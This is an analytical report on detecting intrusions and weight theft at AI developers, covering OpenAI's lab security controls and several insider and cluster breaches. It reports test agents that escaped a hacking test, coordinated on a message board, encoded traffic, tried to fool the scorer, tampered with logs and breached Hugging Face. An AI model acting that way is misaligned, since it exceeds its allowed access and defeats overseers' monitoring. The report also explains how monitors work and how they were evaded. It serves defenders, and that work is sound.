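Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not go to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. In its disclosure, it advises defenders to test such a model before they need it. This should be easier for an AI developer than for most victims because it has its own models, but its responders still need permission to use one without the usual filters.

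The analysis mattered for containing the intrusion as well as for reconstructing it. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Revoking only that quarter would have left the intruder with many working credentials. Hugging Face had already begun replacing a wider set of its secrets as a precaution.

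Investigators used ordinary network flow records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. They also confirmed access to five data sets containing answers to test tasks, and OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, data sets or software it offers to the public.

### Why the alarms weren't enough

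OpenAI's staff treated each early signal as an isolated problem. In June, they let a test continue after it produced the port scan, and in July they repaired a server after the outage. They found the takeover on 5 July and fixed the flaws they knew about, but the same kind of agent went back to the same kind of server two days later.

Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but a week later this information had also not reached the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware on 5 and 6 July of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. At the federal agency in CISA's long exercise, administrators and security analysts likewise investigated different parts of one intrusion without sharing their findings.

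Many research jobs used the same login for the package server, which made it harder to trace a logged request to a specific job. If 500 jobs share a login, a request recorded under it could have come from any of them, and someone has to match times and network addresses to find the right one. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs during the July repairs, but some parts of the rebuilt server still accepted anonymous requests, and logs of those requests don't identify an account.

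OpenAI also seems to have lacked a quick way to stop the tests. It is now building a tool to halt them across the company and clarifying who may decide to pause or end an activity, which suggests that responders did not have both a reliable tool and clear authority to use it. On 27 June, an on-call employee who doubted the advice to continue would have had to argue for interrupting a research job based on one ambiguous alarm.

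Horatau, a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the case was an operational security failure rather than a result about AI capability. For detection, that is mostly right, because human intruders could have benefited from every one of these failures. But the agents' speed made delay more harmful, and Hugging Face drew the same lesson, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Agents can try more paths, replace a failed one faster and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

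### What OpenAI plans to monitor

OpenAI's plan includes several ordinary security measures:

- a common standard of monitoring for identity systems, networks and cluster controls across its research environments
- more sensors on individual machines, to detect suspicious jobs and unexpected gains in permissions
- decoys, and automated probes that check whether the defences still work
- checks for intrusions, data theft and unusual volume on the outgoing connections that remain open
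- the tool for halting tests, which will select them by type of job, type of agent or task.

OpenAI is also extending a method that applies only to AI agents. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's monitors check this text and the agent's actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The monitors previously concentrated on agents that write code for OpenAI's staff. They now also cover the training and testing of the company's frontier models, and OpenAI aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools.

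Under the plan, the monitors should also notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

This rule reverses the decision of 27 June, because it treats doubt as a reason to stop. A response within an hour would also be much faster than the one on 19 July, but it is still slow compared with CISA's Organisation B, which isolated machines in 2 to 20 minutes. An intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a 1 TB checkpoint in 13 minutes. The rule will cause many unnecessary stops if false alarms are common, and OpenAI doesn't publish a false-alarm rate.

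OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about deceiving the test, but OpenAI made the claim after the breach, when it already knew what to look for. The alert could also have been late, because a page 25 hours before the breach would have come about two days after the agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt server.

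No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. According to the company's own analysis, those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that can't succeed honestly seem much more likely to look for another way, so a developer could monitor their runs most closely.

### How a state attacker would differ

These intruders were very noisy. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They scanned the network, crashed a server and stored stolen material in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, says that an outside monitoring service automatically catalogued 544 of the agents' files from two public repositories. By contrast, Volt Typhoon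 studied its victims' normal logins and sometimes did almost nothing for months.

The agents hid some of their activity by encoding messages and using reputable public services, which attract little suspicion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they tried to trick the test's scorer and tamper with logs. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. It also found little evidence that the agents, whose deception was aimed at the automatic scoring, had tried to evade human reviewers.

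A state attacker would put that effort into evading the security team. The delays at OpenAI are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long a stealthy intruder would go unnoticed. Recognising the first takeover took almost nine days, even though there was an alarm on the second day and the agents were so active that they crashed the server. A group that took the same administrator rights and then stayed quiet might have caused neither the alarm nor the crash.

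In other ways, a state group might be easier to detect than these agents were. It would usually have to break in first, which might set off an alarm, while OpenAI had placed the agents inside and given them a machine on which to run programs. Staff also expected a hacking test to look like hacking, so the agents' activity was less likely to raise suspicion. An outside intruder wouldn't normally have that advantage without taking over a test or working from the machines that run them. Security teams at AI developers may need to treat those machines as the place where an attack is hardest to recognise.

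The failures after the alarms are the most directly relevant to other attackers. A state group could exploit a shared login, a key left in readable storage or an unanswered alarm just as well as these agents did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses the accounts that programs use, and recommends monitoring them for unusually fast and persistent activity. Such monitoring would catch a hurried intruder more easily than one who works at the same speed as normal software.

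Only part of OpenAI's new monitoring would help against a human attacker. Someone who logs in with a stolen password produces no chain of thought for OpenAI to read, and a state that uses AI agents can run them on its own computers, where OpenAI can't see their reasoning. The developer would then have to rely on identity records, network monitoring, machine sensors and decoys. OpenAI expects hostile groups to adopt teams of agents, which those groups could instruct to work slowly and quietly.

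The incident provides the least evidence about moving a model's weights. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 MB, and a 1 TB model is nearly 1,400 times as large. None of the alarms that OpenAI describes came from the volume of data leaving its network, and no publicly known theft of 1 TB has tested the new volume checks.

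## Theft, leaks and exposed clusters at other AI organisations

The intruders in four incidents at AI organisations before the OpenAI and Hugging Face compromise were people, and some went unnoticed for months. Court records date nearly every step of one case, but what is publicly known about the other three comes mostly from unnamed sources, company statements and a security vendor's research.

### An engineer with permission to read the files

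Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, the data centres where it trains and serves large models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about their chips and control systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

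Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from the company's network. Ding copied the contents of documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A filter that searched for that information would have found nothing in the PDFs.

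An alarm that relies on confidentiality labels will also go off for harmless transfers if staff put the labels on harmless files. At the trial, Ding's lawyer argued that some documents marked "Confidential" shouldn't have been, and gave a picture of a cartoon as an example, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

The amount of data Ding took was too small to stand out. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, he took 1.4 GB in total, or about 4 MB a day. At that rate, copying a 1 TB model would take almost 700 years. Weights are much harder to take this way than designs, but a thief could still encrypt a checkpoint, which hides everything recognisable except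 its size.

Google might have done better by counting transfers to each outside account, whatever the files contained. It already logged employees' transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and Ding sent more than 1,000 files to one personal account. Outsiders can't tell how many false alarms this would raise, because they don't know how often other employees upload files for innocent reasons.

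| Date | Days since first upload | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | 0 | Ding uploads the first documents |
| 2 May 2023 | 346 | He makes the last upload of the main series |
| 24 November 2023 | 552 | He presents his own AI company to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | 560 | From China, he uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | 566 | Google has noticed the new uploads and questions him |
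| 26 December 2023 | 584 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | 587 | Google learns of the presentation, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |

Google noticed the December uploads within six days. The indictment doesn't explain why Google noticed these and not the earlier ones, though Ding's location or a more direct way of copying could be the reason. Ding told the investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies.

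When investigators searched his network history three weeks later, they found uploads going back 19 months, so Google had kept its records far longer than many victims of state groups. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had signed the statement. If Google had searched his history on 8 December, it could have found the earlier uploads before he made that extra copy.

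Google's system also raised an alarm if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office while he was in China. The alarm should have gone off if Ding connected from a Chinese address on any of those days, but the indictment doesn't say whether he did. When Google's investigator dealt with him on 8 December, the badge records wrongly showed him at the office. Google discovered the trick from camera footage on about 29 December.

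Ding's search for investors finally exposed him. Google reviewed his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself as another company's chief executive. A thief working for a government wouldn't need to raise money at a public event, and might have kept the documents and continued working at Google undetected.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria also found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer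 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding*). In October the United States announced sanctions against entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On the evidence the court accepted, he resembles the insider in RAND's third attacker category, OC3, rather than a state operation, but he went undetected for longer than the average BRICKSTORM intruder.

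### OpenAI's discussion forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technologies, and stole details about the design of the company's AI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article's two unnamed sources said the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

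Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) quotes a short statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company had told its board and employees in 2023 and had identified and fixed the underlying problem. The statement confirms that there was an incident, but not what the hacker took or failed to reach.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, about 15 months before it became public. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reports that the company also didn't notify law enforcement, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. Verdict adds that executives reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The press accounts don't give the evidence for that belief.

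They also don't mention what alerted OpenAI or exactly when the hacker got in. If the reported dates are right, the hacker entered in early 2023 and staff heard about it in April, so the company discovered the intrusion within about four months. But an intruder's earliest known access may not be the first, as Microsoft's investigation of Storm-0558 showed.

Employees' conversations on a forum like this could help someone steal weights later by revealing which model is worth stealing, who works on it and what normal activity looks like. Text takes up so little space that an alarm based on the amount of data transferred would probably miss its theft, so the company would have to look for unusual logins or for an account being used to read far more discussions than usual.

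### Training clusters open to the internet

Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. By default it doesn't check who is using it, so anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster may be able to run programs on it. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, argued that users must keep untrusted machines away from their clusters. It therefore didn't consider the missing login check a vulnerability "or even a bug", according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024).

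Many organisations left their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a hacking campaign that Oligo named ShadowRay. SecurityWeek puts the number of hacked clusters in the hundreds, which fits Oligo's figure of thousands of servers because one cluster contains many.

The attackers took database credentials, the keys that administrators use to log in remotely, access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and data from working AI systems. Many of the clusters ran Ray with full administrator rights. An intruder with those rights could copy a checkpoint or tamper with a training run, though none of these reports mentions the theft of a frontier model. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors.

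MITRE dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The first victims could therefore have had intruders for about six months, but the dates cover the whole campaign and don't give a typical dwell time. The attacks began about two months before the flaw became public.

Even after that, ordinary vulnerability scanners gave little warning. They typically compare a company's installed software with a public list of known flaws. The list included the Ray flaw as CVE-2023-48022 but noted that Anyscale disputed it, and Oligo says most scanners of this type therefore didn't report it.

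Even a scanner that did report it would not establish whether a cluster was exposed, because the same version of Ray can be reasonably safe on an isolated network and open to attack on the internet. A company has to test whether an outsider can connect. Anyscale released tools for checking this after Oligo told it about the attacks. Such a test does not detect an intruder who has already got in, so a company that finds an exposed cluster also has to search it and replace any credentials stored there.

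Most of the hacked clusters were running cryptominers, programs that use a computer's processors to earn cryptocurrency. A miner stands out on an office server because it keeps the processors busy all night, but a training cluster is normally busy all night anyway. Its operators could look for processor use that doesn't belong to any approved job, which would require reliable records of who approved each job. A thief who only copied files would be even harder to detect this way, because copying uses much less processing power.

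Attackers were still exploiting the same flaw in 2025. In its report on a new campaign, Oligo Security counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Attackers could reach these servers but had not necessarily compromised them. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports only that the attacks hit "numerous clusters", where the intruders installed miners and malicious code written by a language model. Oligo sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from large numbers, but other researchers can check such a count by scanning the internet.

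Ray's users can require a secret token for access starting with version 2.52.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). The check is optional, so it doesn't protect a cluster whose owner hasn't turned it on. The OSV database entry still listed the flaw as disputed in August 2026.

### Using Mythos Preview without having its weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its ability to hack, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group wasn't using it for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

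The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) says that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration suggests that the access still worked shortly before publication, and that any alarm at Anthropic or the contractor hadn't yet led anyone to cut the group off.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. These early statements don't establish whether Anthropic or the contractor had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. Microsoft's first explanation of Storm-0558 turned out to be wrong, so a developer's view in the first days of an investigation may change.

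The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the credentials. Monitoring the weight files or the volume of outgoing data would have been little help, because the model was answering requests from an approved account. The developer would have to look for one account in use from several places at once, or at hours when the contractor's staff don't work. The content of the requests may be a poor sign of unauthorised use, because testers try all kinds of things. If the group did avoid cybersecurity, it avoided the requests most likely to attract attention on this model.

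A limited release makes it practical for the developer to check the list of users with each organisation. If 40 organisations have access with 25 users each, the developer can ask every organisation to confirm its list and investigate any device that none of them recognises. This wouldn't stop an approved user from sharing a screen with friends, but it could expose a shared password within days.

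### The public record of stolen weights

No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state group gaining access to the systems where a frontier developer trains or stores its models. The state hackers known as Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft, which also develops AI models, but the investigation of that breach concerned email.

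In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak involved a known break-in, and both became public because someone published the files, which a state that had stolen weights would have good reason not to do.

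How much the silence tells us depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that a state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose also that a developer would have discovered such a theft by now in 40 per cent of cases, and that half of the discovered thefts would have become public. The public would then know about only 20 per cent of thefts. The probability of a theft, given that nobody has heard of one, is

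(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.167

or about 17 per cent, so the silence has barely changed the estimate. If 90 per cent of thefts became public, the same calculation would give about 2.4 per cent. The starting figures are only illustrations, but the incidents at Google and OpenAI give reasons to doubt that 90 per cent would. Google took 587 days to find Ding's first uploads, even though it had recorded them. OpenAI discovered the forum intrusion but didn't announce it, and the public learned of it only because two people spoke to a newspaper.

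A theft might also stay secret when someone other than the victim discovers it. An intelligence agency that finds stolen weights on a foreign computer may warn the developer privately, or tell nobody to protect its source. RAND's national security interviewees described many top-tier attacks that never became public.

The lack of public reports is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and would have to tell somebody they had them to do either. It is also some evidence against a theft that many people know about, since employees and contractors talk to reporters. It is only weak evidence against theft by a small state team that copied the files and kept quiet.

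## What developers, standards and laws require or claim

RAND's 2024 study lists security measures for each of its security levels, including advice on what to monitor to detect covert theft. The list is voluntary, and RAND says it should be used only to judge roughly how much security a set of measures provides. It is still useful because it shows how much specialists expected from detection at each level.

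### What RAND would have a developer monitor

| Level | Records | Who or what examines them | Limits on what can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Every sensitive interaction, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits | Qualified staff on call day and night | None on volume |
| SL3 | The same, plus regular comparison of security software with a trusted copy | Automatic anomaly detection, people who check a sample, decoys | Caps on some ways of reaching the weights |
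| SL4 | Logs that nobody can edit, because the hardware prevents it | Alerts on any traffic outside a short list of known patterns | A hardware cap on every connection |
| SL5 | Everything required at SL4 | Everything required at SL4 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights |

At SL2, "sensitive interactions" include direct access to the weights, work on code that can reach them, and changes to settings that affect security. The developer must also either prevent stray copies of the weights or search its network for them regularly. RAND doesn't list insiders among the attackers SL2 should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

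SL3 adds most of the detection methods that researchers have tested. The automatic system looks for jumps in traffic, unusually long connections, and large model outputs that aren't readable text. It combines each customer's behaviour over many sessions, and all customers' behaviour at any one time, so that an attacker can't avoid detection by opening many accounts. Staff also read a sample of the traffic.

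These measures work best against an intruder who acts quickly. An intruder who spreads a theft over 50 days and 50 servers produces no jump in traffic, and people who read a small sample may never see the intruder's activity. RAND also includes decoys at SL3, but notes that many of its experts thought they didn't work. The Tularosa decoy experiment doesn't settle whether they do, because its network had an unusually large number of decoys.

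SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the company's staff if that is more. Two dozen people working 40 hours a week, with no other duties or holidays, could keep five or six posts staffed around the clock. The same team also has to install updates, review code and test defences, so far fewer would be monitoring alarms overnight. At SL4, RAND calls for about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hacking groups.

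The biggest change at SL4 is in what triggers an alert. The developer lists the few kinds of communication that the protected machines need, and any other kind raises an alert, even if it shows no sign of attack. Staff then either add the new behaviour to the list or treat it as a breach. CISA gave similar advice after its long exercise. RAND applies the rule to machines that do very little, and concedes that a company may not be able to extend it to all its systems.

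At SL4, logs go to a separate network, for instance through a data diode, which carries data in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the sending machine can't delete the logs it has already sent. The intruder can still stop the machine from sending more or make it send false entries, so the company also needs an alarm that goes off when logs stop arriving and a second source to check the logs against.

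Two other SL4 measures deal with intruders who have stolen employees' accounts. RAND suggests a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the wait, an intruder with two engineers' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND also suggests running monitoring systems that most employees can't see or read about. A thief who had learned about the visible system from an engineer's files would still risk setting off one he didn't know existed.

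### Caps that don't depend on an alarm

RAND's suggested limits on outgoing data can conflict. Under one of its SL3 options, researchers can run any code on the weights as long as the total output per year stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. But RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher could then take out 12 GB a year, and all 50 could take out 600 GB, 60 times the suggested annual limit.

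RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model's weights is a tenth of the stored size or less, because a thief can compress the weights or take only part of the model.

At SL4 the cap covers every network connection, and RAND suggests setting it at 5 per cent of the weights per year. At that rate, copying a whole model would take 20 years, and copying a useful tenth would take two. In the race formula, even a defender with a median detection time of 400 days has a 72 per cent chance of finding an intruder within two years. A strict cap can therefore make slow detection useful, which would be hard to achieve with better sensors alone.

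Such a cap is hard to apply to a public service. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, the figure Rinberg assumed for OpenAI, would use up a year's allowance of 50 GB in 72 minutes. RAND lets a developer treat each machine as a separate protected area with its own cap. With 10,000 servers, the allowances add up to about 1.4 TB a day, which is enough to serve the customers. But an intruder who controlled all 10,000 servers could copy the model in less than a day.

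RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap of a few gigabytes a year is realistic for a research cluster that only has to return charts and test scores, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

RAND lists no new monitoring measures for SL5. A company keeps the monitoring from SL4 and puts most of the additional effort into isolation. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, or inside sealed devices that can run the model but can't output the weights. No more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including paper and discs, and several people have to approve each removal. RAND didn't know of any existing version of the sealed devices.

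In 2024, RAND thought that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. An attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge may also know how to defeat the sensors a company uses to detect intrusions, and the company can't measure how often that happens.

### What the SL5 draft adds

Thiergart and colleagues turned this idea into more detailed requirements in March 2026. Their task force, which includes security staff from several AI companies, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

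The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated areas inside a larger network that itself has no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which the draft says should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The developer also monitors the traffic and looks for hidden messages, with the limit as a backup if those measures fail.

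The draft leaves the cap unspecified because the right figure depends on the model's size and the attacker. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where they aren't. To keep the output small, a developer could remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, combine test results before sending them, or move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave.

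This network has no public users. The draft's main example is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, which makes them worth more for internal work than for sales to customers. That avoids the conflict between strict caps and public traffic, but only for models that the company doesn't sell. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model at SL5 could continue to answer requests at all.

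A second group of measures makes the enclaves simple enough to check. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody can type new programs into a live session. The AI chips check the signatures themselves and produce attestations, which are signed statements identifying the running chip and the firmware (built-in software) it started with. The developer checks these continuously and keeps the results in a log that reveals tampering.

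That gives the defender a way to detect tampering that doesn't rely on the computer around the chip. If an intruder replaces the firmware, the chip should either refuse to load it or produce an attestation that doesn't match. This would help against sabotage as well as theft. It wouldn't reveal an intruder who misuses approved code, for example by combining several harmless operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no defence against such combinations. They also say that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the main processor, which an intruder might control.

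For poisoned training data, the draft requires isolation as well as detection because detection may fail. New data must stay in a separate area until it passes automatic checks, and people must review anything the checks flag. The developer must also record which version of the checking software examined each batch, so that staff can recheck old data when a better version appears. They may discover a sabotage attempt long after a model has learned from the data, but they will then know which models to distrust.

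The draft also requires two people to approve important operations on the weights, one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. In Nevo's example of 50 people with full access, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 64 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is 26 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, so it doesn't apply well to a state that sets out to recruit two colleagues. Requiring two approvals can also slow down an emergency response, and the draft reprints a warning about this from the American government catalogue of controls on which it is based.

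The draft covers ordinary intrusion detection only briefly. It refers to that catalogue's general controls for system monitoring and incident handling, but doesn't require a separate set of network sensors or list the logs a developer should keep. It sets response times only for physical alarms. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if protected material is stored in the open, and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A fast theft can finish within 15 minutes, so network alarms should have a deadline at least as strict. Later versions may include one.

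### Whether ordinary standards suit an AI data centre

Companies already certify their data centres against general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover who may read checkpoints or how to protect them from tampering. A company could therefore pass an audit and still have weak control over its checkpoints.

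The same analysis warns that monitoring methods used on office networks may not cope with the amount of data in an AI cluster. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry 45 TB an hour, and a large cluster has thousands of links. Inspecting the contents of all that traffic would be very expensive. Recording only how much data each machine sends, and where, is far cheaper and probably enough to detect a checkpoint being sent to the wrong place.

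Pausing a training run over a suspected intrusion is also expensive, because the processors sit idle. In an illustrative run using 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each, a one-hour pause would cost $200,000, and one such pause a day because of false alarms would cost $73 million a year. Costs like these are one reason a manager might want more evidence before stopping a run.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 specialists, lists management networks and covert channels as other ways for data to leave besides the main network. Operators use a management network to restart or repair machines when the normal connection fails. It often has powerful access, and a sensor on the main network won't record what passes through it, so a cap on outgoing data has to cover both networks.

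### What the developers say about themselves

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its limits on outgoing data is among the more specific public statements. It described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only authorised programs to run on employees' machines. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

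Even a developer that had egress limits and two-person approval in place did not claim to stop the attackers who are hardest to detect. Two-person approval should still hinder a state group with one stolen account, but whether it does depends on how easily the group can get a second one. The announcement gave no test results.

Google DeepMind linked its plans to RAND's scale. IFP, an American think tank, criticised those plans in an essay by one of the researchers behind the RAND study. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone states. Its 2025 framework recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These were recommendations for future capabilities, so they don't show which level the company had reached.

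IFP was harsher about OpenAI, saying the company had committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since responded to the Hugging Face attack by publishing a plan for faster alerts and automatic pauses. The plan is much more concrete, but it addresses one incident in which the intruders were the company's own agents.

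xAI and Meta, the other two large American developers, said less. In 2025 xAI claimed its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from hacking, but didn't say which attackers it expected to stop. Companies revise these documents often, so any of these positions may have changed.

No developer appears to publish a detection rate, a typical time to detection, or an outside audit that tests either. OpenAI's timeline of the 2026 attack comes closest, but it gives the delays for only one group of very conspicuous intruders. Customers and governments can learn from companies' documents which controls the companies say they have, but not how often intruders get past those controls.

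IFP offers an economic explanation for weak security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on protection may fall behind rivals that don't. Both problems get worse when outsiders can't tell a well-defended company from a badly defended one, because the careful company gets no credit for its spending.

### When a company has to report a breach

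Three sets of rules could require a frontier developer to report a theft of weights. They differ most in whether the theft alone is enough to require a report.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant event | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | Largely follows California |
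| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware that its model is involved | When the company discovers the incident | When the company determines that an incident has occurred |
| Does theft without injury count? | Yes, if the breach is serious | Not by itself | Apparently not by itself |

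Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Code, signatories send updates at least every four weeks after the first report and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines.

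California's law has applied since January 2026. If a state-backed group copied a model and kept it on its own computers, the theft would probably not injure anyone for months, if ever, and any injury might be impossible to trace to the stolen copy. The developer would then have no duty to report the theft under this part of the law. The law could still cover a theft that caused other harm, but not one in which the group only kept the copy.

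The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition than California's. It covered theft of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and seem to have added the condition of death or injury, but they kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect in January 2027.

RAND's advice is stricter than either state's law. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that companies report severe breaches to law enforcement, even if they are only suspected. OpenAI did not report the 2023 theft from its discussion forum to law enforcement.

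### Why a deadline doesn't find the intruder

All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident. Suppose that an intruder enters on day 0, copies the weights on day 100, and is discovered on day 400. The EU report is due on day 405. If the EU cut its deadline from five days to one, the report would be due on day 401, but the dwell time would still be 400 days, and the weights would still have been copied 300 days before discovery.

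How a rule defines the start of a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days it allows. At OpenAI, an alarm went off on 27 June 2026, but staff did not recognise until 5 July that agents had taken over the package server. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June if counted from the alarm, or on 8 July if counted from recognition. Counting from recognition gives a company more time to report if it is slow to work out what an alarm means. The same eight-day difference could arise in a theft of weights.

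A reporting duty may discourage a company from looking for intrusions, since it can't be late in reporting one it never finds. A duty to monitor would counter that incentive. The EU Code partly addresses this by committing signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. It doesn't set a maximum time to detection, and a regulator would find one hard to enforce because nobody can measure how long an undetected intrusion has lasted.

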